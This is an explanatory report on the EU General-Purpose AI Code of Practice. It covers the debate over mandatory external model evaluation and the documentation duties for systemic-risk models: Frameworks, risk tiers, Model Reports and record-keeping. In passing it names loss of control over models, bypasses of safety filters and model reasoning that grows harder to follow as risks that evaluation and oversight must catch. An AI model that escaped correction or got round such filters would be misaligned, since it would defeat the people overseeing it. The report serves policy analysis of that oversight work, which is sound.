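# External model evaluation and documentation duties in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

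## What is the Code of Practice, and who has to follow it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document companies can use to show that their AI models meet the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to documenting how they manage the risk of large-scale harm, and to having outsiders evaluate each model before release unless an exemption applies.

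Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. Signing is one way to meet those duties.

### The two levels of duty in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. Large language models, which power chatbots, are the most familiar example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The working threshold is 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) in training, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

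Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation and supply information to the authorities and to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Free and open-source models get some relief from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

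Systemic risk is what triggers the higher level of duty, in Article 55. The Act defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The text of the article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces under *Article 55*, gives providers of these models four further duties:

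- **Article 55(1)(a):** evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- **Article 55(1)(b):** assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Article 55(1)(c):** track and document serious incidents, and report them to the authorities without undue delay along with possible corrective measures.
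- **Article 55(1)(d):** keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

A provider needs to know which level applies before it has finished testing, so the Act uses a threshold that the provider can check against its own training plans. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times CSET's figure for general-purpose models as a whole. In July 2025, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above this threshold. Once a model qualifies, the provider must notify the Commission without delay. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes this as a legal obligation, and it applies whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

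The European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact, but the presumption of systemic risk uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 training operations. As training runs grow, a model may pass this threshold and still be well behind the most advanced models. Article 52 therefore allows a provider to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the impact to be equivalent.

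Notifications go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities have no role in this supervision.

### What a code of practice is

Article 55 sets out general duties. It requires a company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify which tests to run or when to stop a release. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to comply with whatever part of the law the standard covers. Standards take years to write, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code until a harmonised standard appears.

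The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts and opened the drafting process in July 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part through three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The experts worked in groups, and nine of them are named on the safety chapter. Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald, computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

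Two of the Code's three chapters are for all providers. The Transparency chapter offers a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55 and so, as the European Commission notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), matters only to a small number of companies. Its numbered Commitments are divided into Measures, which state what Signatories (providers that have signed the Code) will do. Recitals at the front guide interpretation, and appendices at the back contain much of the technical detail.

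### What signing gives a provider, and what it does not

A company signs up to the Code when a senior person with authority to bind it signs a form, and it may leave out chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed all three chapters. A provider with no systemic-risk model may also sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models will follow that chapter.

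The benefit of signing is mostly procedural. The European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* (2025) that enforcement for Signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55(2)) and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

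Signing the Code does not settle whether a provider has obeyed the law. Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, and when the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, the legislators stated in recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. These texts do not support CSET's July 2025 claim that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", which it described as a strong incentive to sign. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists among its objectives a guide for demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A Signatory could be found in breach of Article 55 even after carrying out every Measure, and a provider could depart from the Code and still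 be within the law.

The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding legal instrument that might have given the Code more weight. CSET had expected the Commission to use that power. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, publishes its assessment, and monitors with the Board whether the code achieves its aims.

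The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they have. It therefore seems that any fine must be based on a breach of the Act, and that departing from the Code could at most be evidence of one. A Signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, Signatories will be invited to sign the new version.

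Since February 2026 a Signatory Taskforce, which the Signatories established and the AI Office chairs, has worked on applying the Code consistently across companies.

### The four specified risks

Under Measure 2.1, Signatories run a structured search for the systemic risks of each model. They draw up a list of candidates, taking into account incidents, similar models and information from the AI Office, and then analyse the nature and sources of each. Four risks skip this selection. Appendix 1.4 names them as specified systemic risks, and every Signatory must take them up for every model that the chapter covers:

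- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model helps someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to cause an accident of that kind.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables attacks on computer systems at a large scale or a high level of sophistication.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take important decisions, through deception or targeted persuasion.

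Official summaries sometimes give a longer list. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside these four. Such threats can count as systemic risks under the Act, but providers identify them through the open-ended search, where they have more say over which risks to include. A provider cannot dismiss any of the specified four at the outset as irrelevant to its model. It has to write scenarios of how the harm might come about, analyse the risk, and determine whether it is acceptable before release.

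### When the duties apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties were law, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It asked providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, and promised that the AI Office would treat Signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not immediately carry out every commitment. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

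The July 2026 amendment postponed a large part of the AI Act, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The delay applies to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in certain regulated products and sensitive uses. Their main requirements now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Two ways of checking a provider

An outsider can check a company's records or test its product. For example, an inspector might go through a car maker's files to confirm that the engineers ran every brake test in the company's safety manual, recorded the results and repaired the faults they found. The inspector then signs a compliance attestation, which is a statement that an organisation has done what a rule or its own policy requires. A testing laboratory might instead buy one of the cars and drive it into a concrete barrier with dummies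 in the seats to see how well it protects passengers, which doesn't require the manual. The equivalent for AI is capability measurement, which means testing a model to find out what it can do, without relying on the provider's documents.

A company can pass an audit of whether it follows its own safety policy and still release a dangerous model, because the policy may be weak. Testing the model could reveal the danger, but not whether the company follows its policy. For example, a laboratory might establish that a model gives real help to someone trying to culture a dangerous virus, but somebody would have to look inside the company to learn whether it then put in place the safeguards its policy prescribes for such a model.

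Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter both evaluate their models and review their own compliance. Under Measure 3.2, they test what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Under Measure 1.3, they review whether they have followed their Safety and Security Framework, the company-wide document that sets out how they assess and limit systemic risks. They must do this at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and the review must cover any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. A company could have no departures to report even if nobody outside it had ever tested its models.

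## Does the AI Act itself require outside evaluation?

The AI Act does not require outside evaluation. Providers must evaluate every model with systemic risk, but they can do all the testing with their own staff. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires Signatories to bring in independent external evaluators before release unless one of two exemptions applies. During the drafting of the Code, Microsoft and a German trade association objected that such a duty goes beyond the law. They had a good case based on the Act's wording. But no provider has to sign the Code, so the strength of the objection depends on how practical it is to comply with the Act in some other way.

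### What the Act requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires "model evaluation", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to a state-of-the-art standard, but doesn't specify who should do it.

Recital 114 mentions external testing, but a recital cannot create a duty of its own. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose, and courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 114 calls on providers to run the necessary evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and to test the model adversarially, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" makes internal and external testing alternatives. "As appropriate" is harder to interpret, because it could leave the choice to the provider or to a code of practice.

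Annex XI lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, and its second section applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. They must also describe, "where applicable", the measures they took for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". A provider that tested only in-house could therefore complete this section truthfully and in full.

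Some providers may still be unable to comply without outside help. For example, to test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. A company without it could hardly claim that its tests reflected the state of the art, as Article 55(1)(a) requires. The provision would in effect require that company to get outside help, though a developer with enough specialists of its own could still test alone.

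### How the rule changed from draft to draft

The independent experts published three drafts before the final text. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), released on 14 November, had the simplest rule. Under Sub-Measure 17.1, Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators". The rule had no exceptions, although "sufficient" was open to interpretation. Sub-Measure 17.2 added independent testing after deployment, "as appropriate".

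The chairs were clearly undecided. In a box of open questions above the rule, they asked under what conditions outside assessment before deployment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary". In another box, they asked what makes a third-party evaluator appropriate and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) offered some answers. Measure 16.1 still required outside assessment before a model went on the market, but only for those systemic risks that met at least one of two conditions:

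- **Additional risk:** the Signatory could not provide sufficient evidence that the model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market.
- **Missing expertise:** the Signatory lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national security information.

This draft also introduced an exception for Signatories that searched in good faith for a qualified assessor and found none. They could rely on their own assessment if they justified this in their Model Report, the document that gives the AI Office the risk assessment of one model and the reasons for releasing it.

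The European Commission published its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025, after another 336 written submissions. Commitment II.11 made outside assessment the general rule. Signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before placing a model on the market, unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". They would also facilitate exploratory assessments by outsiders after release.

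The December draft already required a provider to produce evidence that its model added no risk if it wanted to avoid outside assessment, so the March draft was a smaller change than it might appear. But the commitment in the March draft no longer mentioned missing expertise, so a company's skill at testing its own models did not affect whether it needed outside assessors. Large developers, which can hire almost any specialist they want, therefore lost an argument for avoiding outside assessment.

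The final text of July 2025 kept outside evaluation as the default. A Signatory can go without it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, or if the Signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

Over the same eight months, the external evaluators' task became narrower. The November draft suggested that independent experts might also review a provider's Framework and its reports on individual models. In December, the chairs only encouraged Signatories to arrange such reviews. Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations, so the external evaluators it requires measure what a model can do, not whether the company follows its own Framework.

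### The objection from industry

The most detailed objection is in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned five-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register. An entry there, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, as the filer and the federal economics ministry as a recipient on 8 April 2025. The company's main entry, Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025), states that it does its own lobbying and only in its own interest, so the paper can safely count as Microsoft's view.

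Microsoft argued that the Act requires providers to assess risks but "does not mandate a specific method for doing so", and that recital 114 explicitly lets them choose internal or external testing. It also objected on practical grounds that the science of evaluation is young, few outsiders have the necessary expertise, and nobody yet has reliable criteria for judging whether an external test is valid. It concluded that requiring external testing would use up limited resources for managing risk without a clear benefit.

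Microsoft proposed making outside assessment optional. The Code would encourage it only when three conditions all held: the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. Two of these conditions come from the December draft, where either one was enough to require outside assessment. Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would not have encouraged a company with a strong internal team to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its model.

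Microsoft had already objected to the previous draft's terms for outside testing in a February 2025 paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. That draft would have given evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support to do their work well. Microsoft argued that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of the industry, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict conditions. It preferred a variety of methods after a model's release, such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

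eco, a German internet industry association with about 1,000 member companies, made the same legal point. In eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the association described external testing under recital 114 as an option and "not an obligation". It added that outside auditors could endanger trade secrets and the security of the models. eco also had a constitutional concern: the Act is a democratically agreed balance of interests, so anyone who wants to add to it should go through the legislature.

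These submissions are not fully independent of each other. According to its register entry, Microsoft is a member of eco and helps write the position papers of the associations it belongs to. But others read the Act similarly. The news site The Decoder wrote in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the Act did not yet provide for external audits of this kind. The law firm Freshfields wrote more generally, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), that the first draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act".

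Supporters of mandatory outside assessment argued mainly that it was good policy. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called it arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. They argued that evaluators have wide discretion over how they test a model, so a company that relies on internal tests both designs the test and judges the results. They wanted the Code to require outside assessment by default and to exempt a provider only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final text is more lenient because it also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer".

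Soder and Oueslati compared the duty with the annual independent audit that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. They also pointed to medical devices and machinery, and asked how the most powerful AI models can be exempt from third-party assessment if syringes and boilers need it. This is a strong argument for having the duty, but it is awkward as a reply to the legal objection. EU legislators wrote the platform audit into Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, but they did not write a requirement for outside checks into Article 55 of the AI Act.

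### How the chairs and the Commission replied

The chairs had addressed an earlier form of the objection in their notes to the December draft. Providers had told them that strict mandates were premature while the field of evaluators was so new, and that they feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would effectively need an outsider's permission to release a model. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs replied that the new text specified when outside assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary, "in line with our interpretation of Recital 114".

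On this reading, the words "as appropriate" leave a gap that a code of practice may fill. Article 56 gives the chairs some support because codes under it should cover measures and procedures for assessing systemic risks. A code that only repeated the Act would be useless for this purpose. The chairs responded to the fear of pre-approval by saying that the assessor would have no veto, since a Signatory would submit the outside results only at release, in its Model Report, and could disagree with them.

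But the chairs wrote this about a rule that covered only some risks. The argument is harder to make for a general default, which presumes that outside testing is usually appropriate, because nothing in the recital suggests that it is.

By July 2025 the chairs were putting more emphasis on the Code being voluntary. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with the duties for models with systemic risk, which implies there are other ways. They also mention "challenging legal constraints" on the drafting, but don't say what they were.

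The European Commission similarly replies that the Code helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones". This is correct as a matter of binding law, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a company that wants the benefits of signing must still accept a duty that isn't in the Act.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a formal opinion on the Code. It concluded that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The AI Board also found the Code adequate. *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, reports that the assessment covered incident reporting, cybersecurity and the documentation duties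 in both sections of Annex XI.

A finding that the Code is adequate doesn't mean that everything in it is necessary. If a by-law requires dog owners to have a fence high enough to keep their dogs in, and an inspector confirms that two metres is adequate, an owner with a fence of one and a half metres may still be within the law. Similarly, the Commission's opinion supports a Signatory that uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't establish that a provider without them is in breach of Article 55.

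Industry groups became less critical after the final text was published, even though it kept the default. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final text closer to the wording of the law than the early drafts, but still criticised its "very extensive but vaguely worded" testing duties. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed a "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

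### How free are the other routes?

The objection is correct that the Act does not generally require outside evaluation, but it does not follow that the Code exceeds the law. A voluntary code can include commitments that go beyond the law without changing anyone's legal duties, just as a company can promise its customers a longer guarantee than the statutory one. Providers that don't sign the Code can still show compliance by other means, so the Code would exceed the law in practice only if those means were unrealistic.

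A provider that refuses to sign the Code seems to have a fairly strong case for relying on internal testing. It could present rigorous internal evaluations to the AI Office and point to the word "or" in recital 114. The AI Office would find it hard to treat the lack of outside evaluators, by itself, as a breach, though it could still find the internal tests too weak.

A provider that objects only to outside evaluation, however, would have to opt out of the whole Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission warns that opting out of a chapter means losing the easier way to demonstrate compliance with the corresponding duties. The Code also influences how the AI Office examines companies that rejected it. In the gap analysis that the Commission recommends to non-signatories, the provider would have to explain why it used no outside evaluators, even though the Act does not require them.

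Industry had expected the Code to have this kind of influence, and to some extent wanted it. In September 2024, before the first draft appeared, the technology trade association CCIA published recommendations for making the Code "industry's key reference for compliance" (CCIA, 2024). Companies that depart from a document with that status will face pressure, whether or not they have signed it.

The objection was stronger in spring 2025. Until the 2026 amendment, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, so a provider reading the March draft could reasonably worry that a voluntary promise to use outside evaluators would later bind everyone.

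The duty could still spread gradually to non-signatories. Article 55(1)(a) requires every provider's evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which depends partly on what leading developers do. If most of them use outside evaluators because the Code requires it, the AI Office could argue that the state of the art now includes outside evaluation. A non-signatory would then have to answer that argument under the Act itself.

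## What must a provider document, for whom and by when?

Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter produce four layers of paper: the company-wide Framework, a Model Report for each model, more detailed records that the AI Office can request and, in some cases, public summaries. Samwald and colleagues set different terms for each layer:

| Document | Who sees it | Redactions | How long the provider keeps it |
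|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office | None | No period stated |
| Model Report | AI Office | Only those that national security law requires | No period stated |
| Detailed records | AI Office, on request | No provision for any | Four technical descriptions: at least 10 years after release |
| Summaries | The public | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No period stated |

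Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a company can give it an unredacted document without making it public. The Transparency chapter's standard form, the Model Documentation Form, has its own rules. The AI Office gets its part of the form only on request, downstream providers get theirs, and Signatories keep old versions until ten years after release, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs.

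### The Framework

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks, including measures it has only planned. The Framework must also contain:

- the trigger points at which the company runs quick tests on a model between full assessments, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers, and the reasons for them;
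- an outline of the safeguards that each tier would require;
- estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed with a model, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and how the company updates the Framework.

A risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk that determines which safeguards a model needs. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define tiers for each of the four specified risks, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Defining that tier in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit a test result. But the company chooses the tiers itself and may change them later. Measure 1.3 limits this freedom a little by requiring every update to have a version number, a date and a changelog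 explaining what changed and why.

The time estimates may be ranges or probability distributions, and companies may draw on forecasts they have made together. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at the Signatory Taskforce's third meeting considered combining estimates from different companies into an industry-wide view. The estimates give the AI Office some warning of when a company may reach a tier, and let it check the company's judgement later. If a company expected to reach a tier in three years but reached it in one, the AI Office has reason to trust its other estimates less.

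Measure 1.2 commits Signatories to following their Framework, with quick tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before release. Measure 1.3 requires them to keep the Framework up to date and review it at least once a year. Measure 1.4 requires them to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. A Signatory confirms a document when it gives the approvals that its own governance rules require, so slow internal approval can delay the start of the five days.

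### What a filled-in Framework looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and marked which passages are based on the Code, which on California law and which on neither.

The November 2025 version has two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches tier 1 when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For tier 2, the challenges would take the expert 40 hours. The imaginary developer promises different safeguards for each:

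| | Tier 1 (8-hour challenges) | Tier 2 (40-hour challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model | Security against sophisticated state-level attackers; advance notice to government cybersecurity agencies |
| Before release | Identity checks for users of advanced cyber capabilities; monitoring for criminal use; training and filters against harmful outputs | Access to dual-use cyber capabilities only for highly vetted users; real-time monitoring; usage limits |

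An outsider could check a commitment like this by measuring how long a task the model can complete and seeing whether the matching safeguards are in place. But the outsider cannot tell from the tiers whether those safeguards are strong enough. METR warns that they "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier", and it doesn't consider the template state of the art, the standard that Commitment 1 sets for a Framework.

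The template's passage on trigger points has a similar gap. In it, the developer promises quick tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each phase of later training, and before giving new teams or tools access to the model. The justification is only a bracketed placeholder, which each company has to fill in itself.

For chemical and biological weapons, METR uses a less direct measure. The tier covers models that would make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. METR presumes a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on related benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had taken precautions in case those models were already that dangerous. A laboratory study with novices could overturn the presumption.

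The same tier leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are very hard to obtain. These are reasonable arguments, but the specified risk in Appendix 1.4 covers all four kinds of weapon. A company that copied the template would have no tier for radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI Office would need to read the definitions closely to notice this, since the heading still covers the whole category.

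Harmful manipulation seems to be the hardest of the four risks to put into tiers. In the August 2025 version, METR listed possible safeguards against it but left the tier's definition blank. The companies have had to work on the same problem. CADE reports that the Taskforce meeting on forecasting also discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

### The Model Report: what the model is and why the company released it

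Commitment 7 requires a Model Report before release, separate from the Framework, because a sound Framework does not guarantee that the decision to release a particular model is sound. One report may cover several closely connected models, and small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's architecture, training, capabilities and expected uses, including use inside the company to develop or oversee other models. The company must also describe how the model's versions differ in their risks and safeguards. It must supply the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and a specification of how it intends the model to behave. The AI Office can then compare the intended behaviour with the test results.

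Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and give the safety margins it applied. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold", and describe how it decided to proceed with the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. A company that released a model after an evaluator had advised against it would have to explain what part that advice played.

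The second of these requirements is especially useful to a critical reader. Suppose a company accepts the biological risk of its model because a filter blocks almost all dangerous requests. This argument would obviously fail if someone found a reliable way past the filter. If the company writes this down and researchers later publish such a method, that is a reason to update the report under Measure 7.6. The company can hardly call the discovery irrelevant, because it named the condition itself. It could still choose vague or unlikely conditions, but anyone who understood the argument could see what it had omitted.

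Under Measure 7.5, the company must also use the Model Report to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the wider risk landscape, such as an architecture that makes training much cheaper or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Companies guard some of this information closely, which may explain why they would hesitate to publish a full Model Report.

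### The evidence behind the argument

Measure 7.3 requires a company to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The company therefore cannot report only reassuring tests, although it makes the first judgement about which tests are relevant. For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the technical work to bring out a model's full abilities). It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human performance.

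The report must compare the risk with all safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The comparison shows how heavily the provider relies on its safeguards. If a model is dangerous without its filters, the case for release depends on the filters working, so readers know to check the evidence for the filters first.

The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the AI Office see what the model did. Scores alone can mislead, even when the company reports them honestly, because a model may do badly on a test if it refuses to answer or if a software fault cuts its answers short. The company must also include any other record of the model's actions that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

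Five samples are enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. If a proportion *p* of the outputs has a fault, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that five samples show it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% |

From five samples, the AI Office would probably notice that a model had refused half the questions, but it would usually miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in a hundred attempts. It would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Measure 7.3 lets it ask for a "sufficiently large number" afterwards, so the five are best understood as a minimum for deciding where to look further. The provider draws the samples itself, and the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

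The report must describe the access and resources that internal testers and external evaluators had. The company may instead have the external evaluators send their part directly to the AI Office. These details help in judging a reassuring result, since a team that had three days and a heavily restricted model might find nothing wrong only because of those limits. If the company claims that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which reduces several of its duties, the report must justify the claim. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

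Measure 7.4 requires the company to give the AI Office any available reports from its independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers. The company must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used none, which exemption applies and why.

However, the company has to include these reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A restrictive contract could therefore keep an evaluator's full report out of the Model Report. The company would probably still have to disclose the scores, because the duty in Measure 7.3 to provide all relevant results seems to cover external evaluations too. The AI Office might then have the scores without the evaluator's interpretation of them.

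### One release through the calendar

A hypothetical company has never released a model with systemic risk. It notifies the Commission of its first such model on 30 August 2027, plans to release it on 5 October, and leaves every task until the last permitted day.

| Date | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Article 52(1) |
| 21 September | Confirms its Framework | Measure 1.1 |
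| 28 September | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Measure 1.4 |
| 5 October | Releases the model and provides the Model Report, or an interim version | Measure 7.7 |
| 26 October | Provides the full Model Report, if it used the permitted delay | Measure 7.7 |
| April 2028 | Provides an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Measure 7.6 |
| October 2028 | Reviews its Framework | Measure 1.3 |

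The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 27 September) and at least two weeks before release (by 21 September), so the earlier date applies. If the company had notified the Commission in early April, while the model was still in training, it would have had to confirm the Framework by early May, five months before release.

On this schedule, the AI Office receives the Framework one week before the public can use the model, and the Model Report on the day of release. These Measures do not require the company to wait for a reply. The documents help the AI Office supervise a model already on the market, and a company that wanted comments before release would have to send the documents early.

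The company may delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report need only contain the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which includes the justification for release but not the evaluation results, samples or external reports. People could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives the evidence it needs to check that justification.

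The six-monthly update applies only to the company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip it in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed since the last report; the company will release a more capable model in less than a month; or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A company that replaces its best model every five months might rarely have to write a six-monthly update, though each new model would need its own report.

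The company must also revise the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. This could happen, for instance, because of a serious incident, a new way of using the model, or better tests that cast doubt on the old results.

The rule is stricter when the company itself changes the model. Suppose that in January 2028 it adds a tool that lets the model run programs on other computers, and this undermines the original justification. The company must then finish a new full risk assessment and update the report before it launches the tool. The AI Office may still not see the new assessment until after the launch, because the company has five business days after confirming the update to give the office access and can also request the 15-day delay here.

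### Records for the AI Office on request

Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep detailed descriptions of four things up to date: the model's architecture, how it fits into larger AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. According to Zacherl's edition, this Measure covers the documentation in Section 2 of Annex XI, which also binds companies that reject the Code, so they still need most of this material.

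Signatories must also keep track of their processes and key decisions in managing systemic risk, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods. They don't have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. A Model Report presents the reasons for release in their final form. In a dispute, notes from the time could show that managers acted for other reasons, or that they decided before the tests were finished.

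The ten-year minimum appears directly after the list of four descriptions and seems to apply only to them. METR reads it this way in its template, where the developer promises to keep the four descriptions for ten years but only to "track" the rest. Measure 9.4 sets a separate minimum of five years for records of serious incidents. The Code sets no period for records of key decisions, which may be the hardest to reconstruct later.

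### What the public gets

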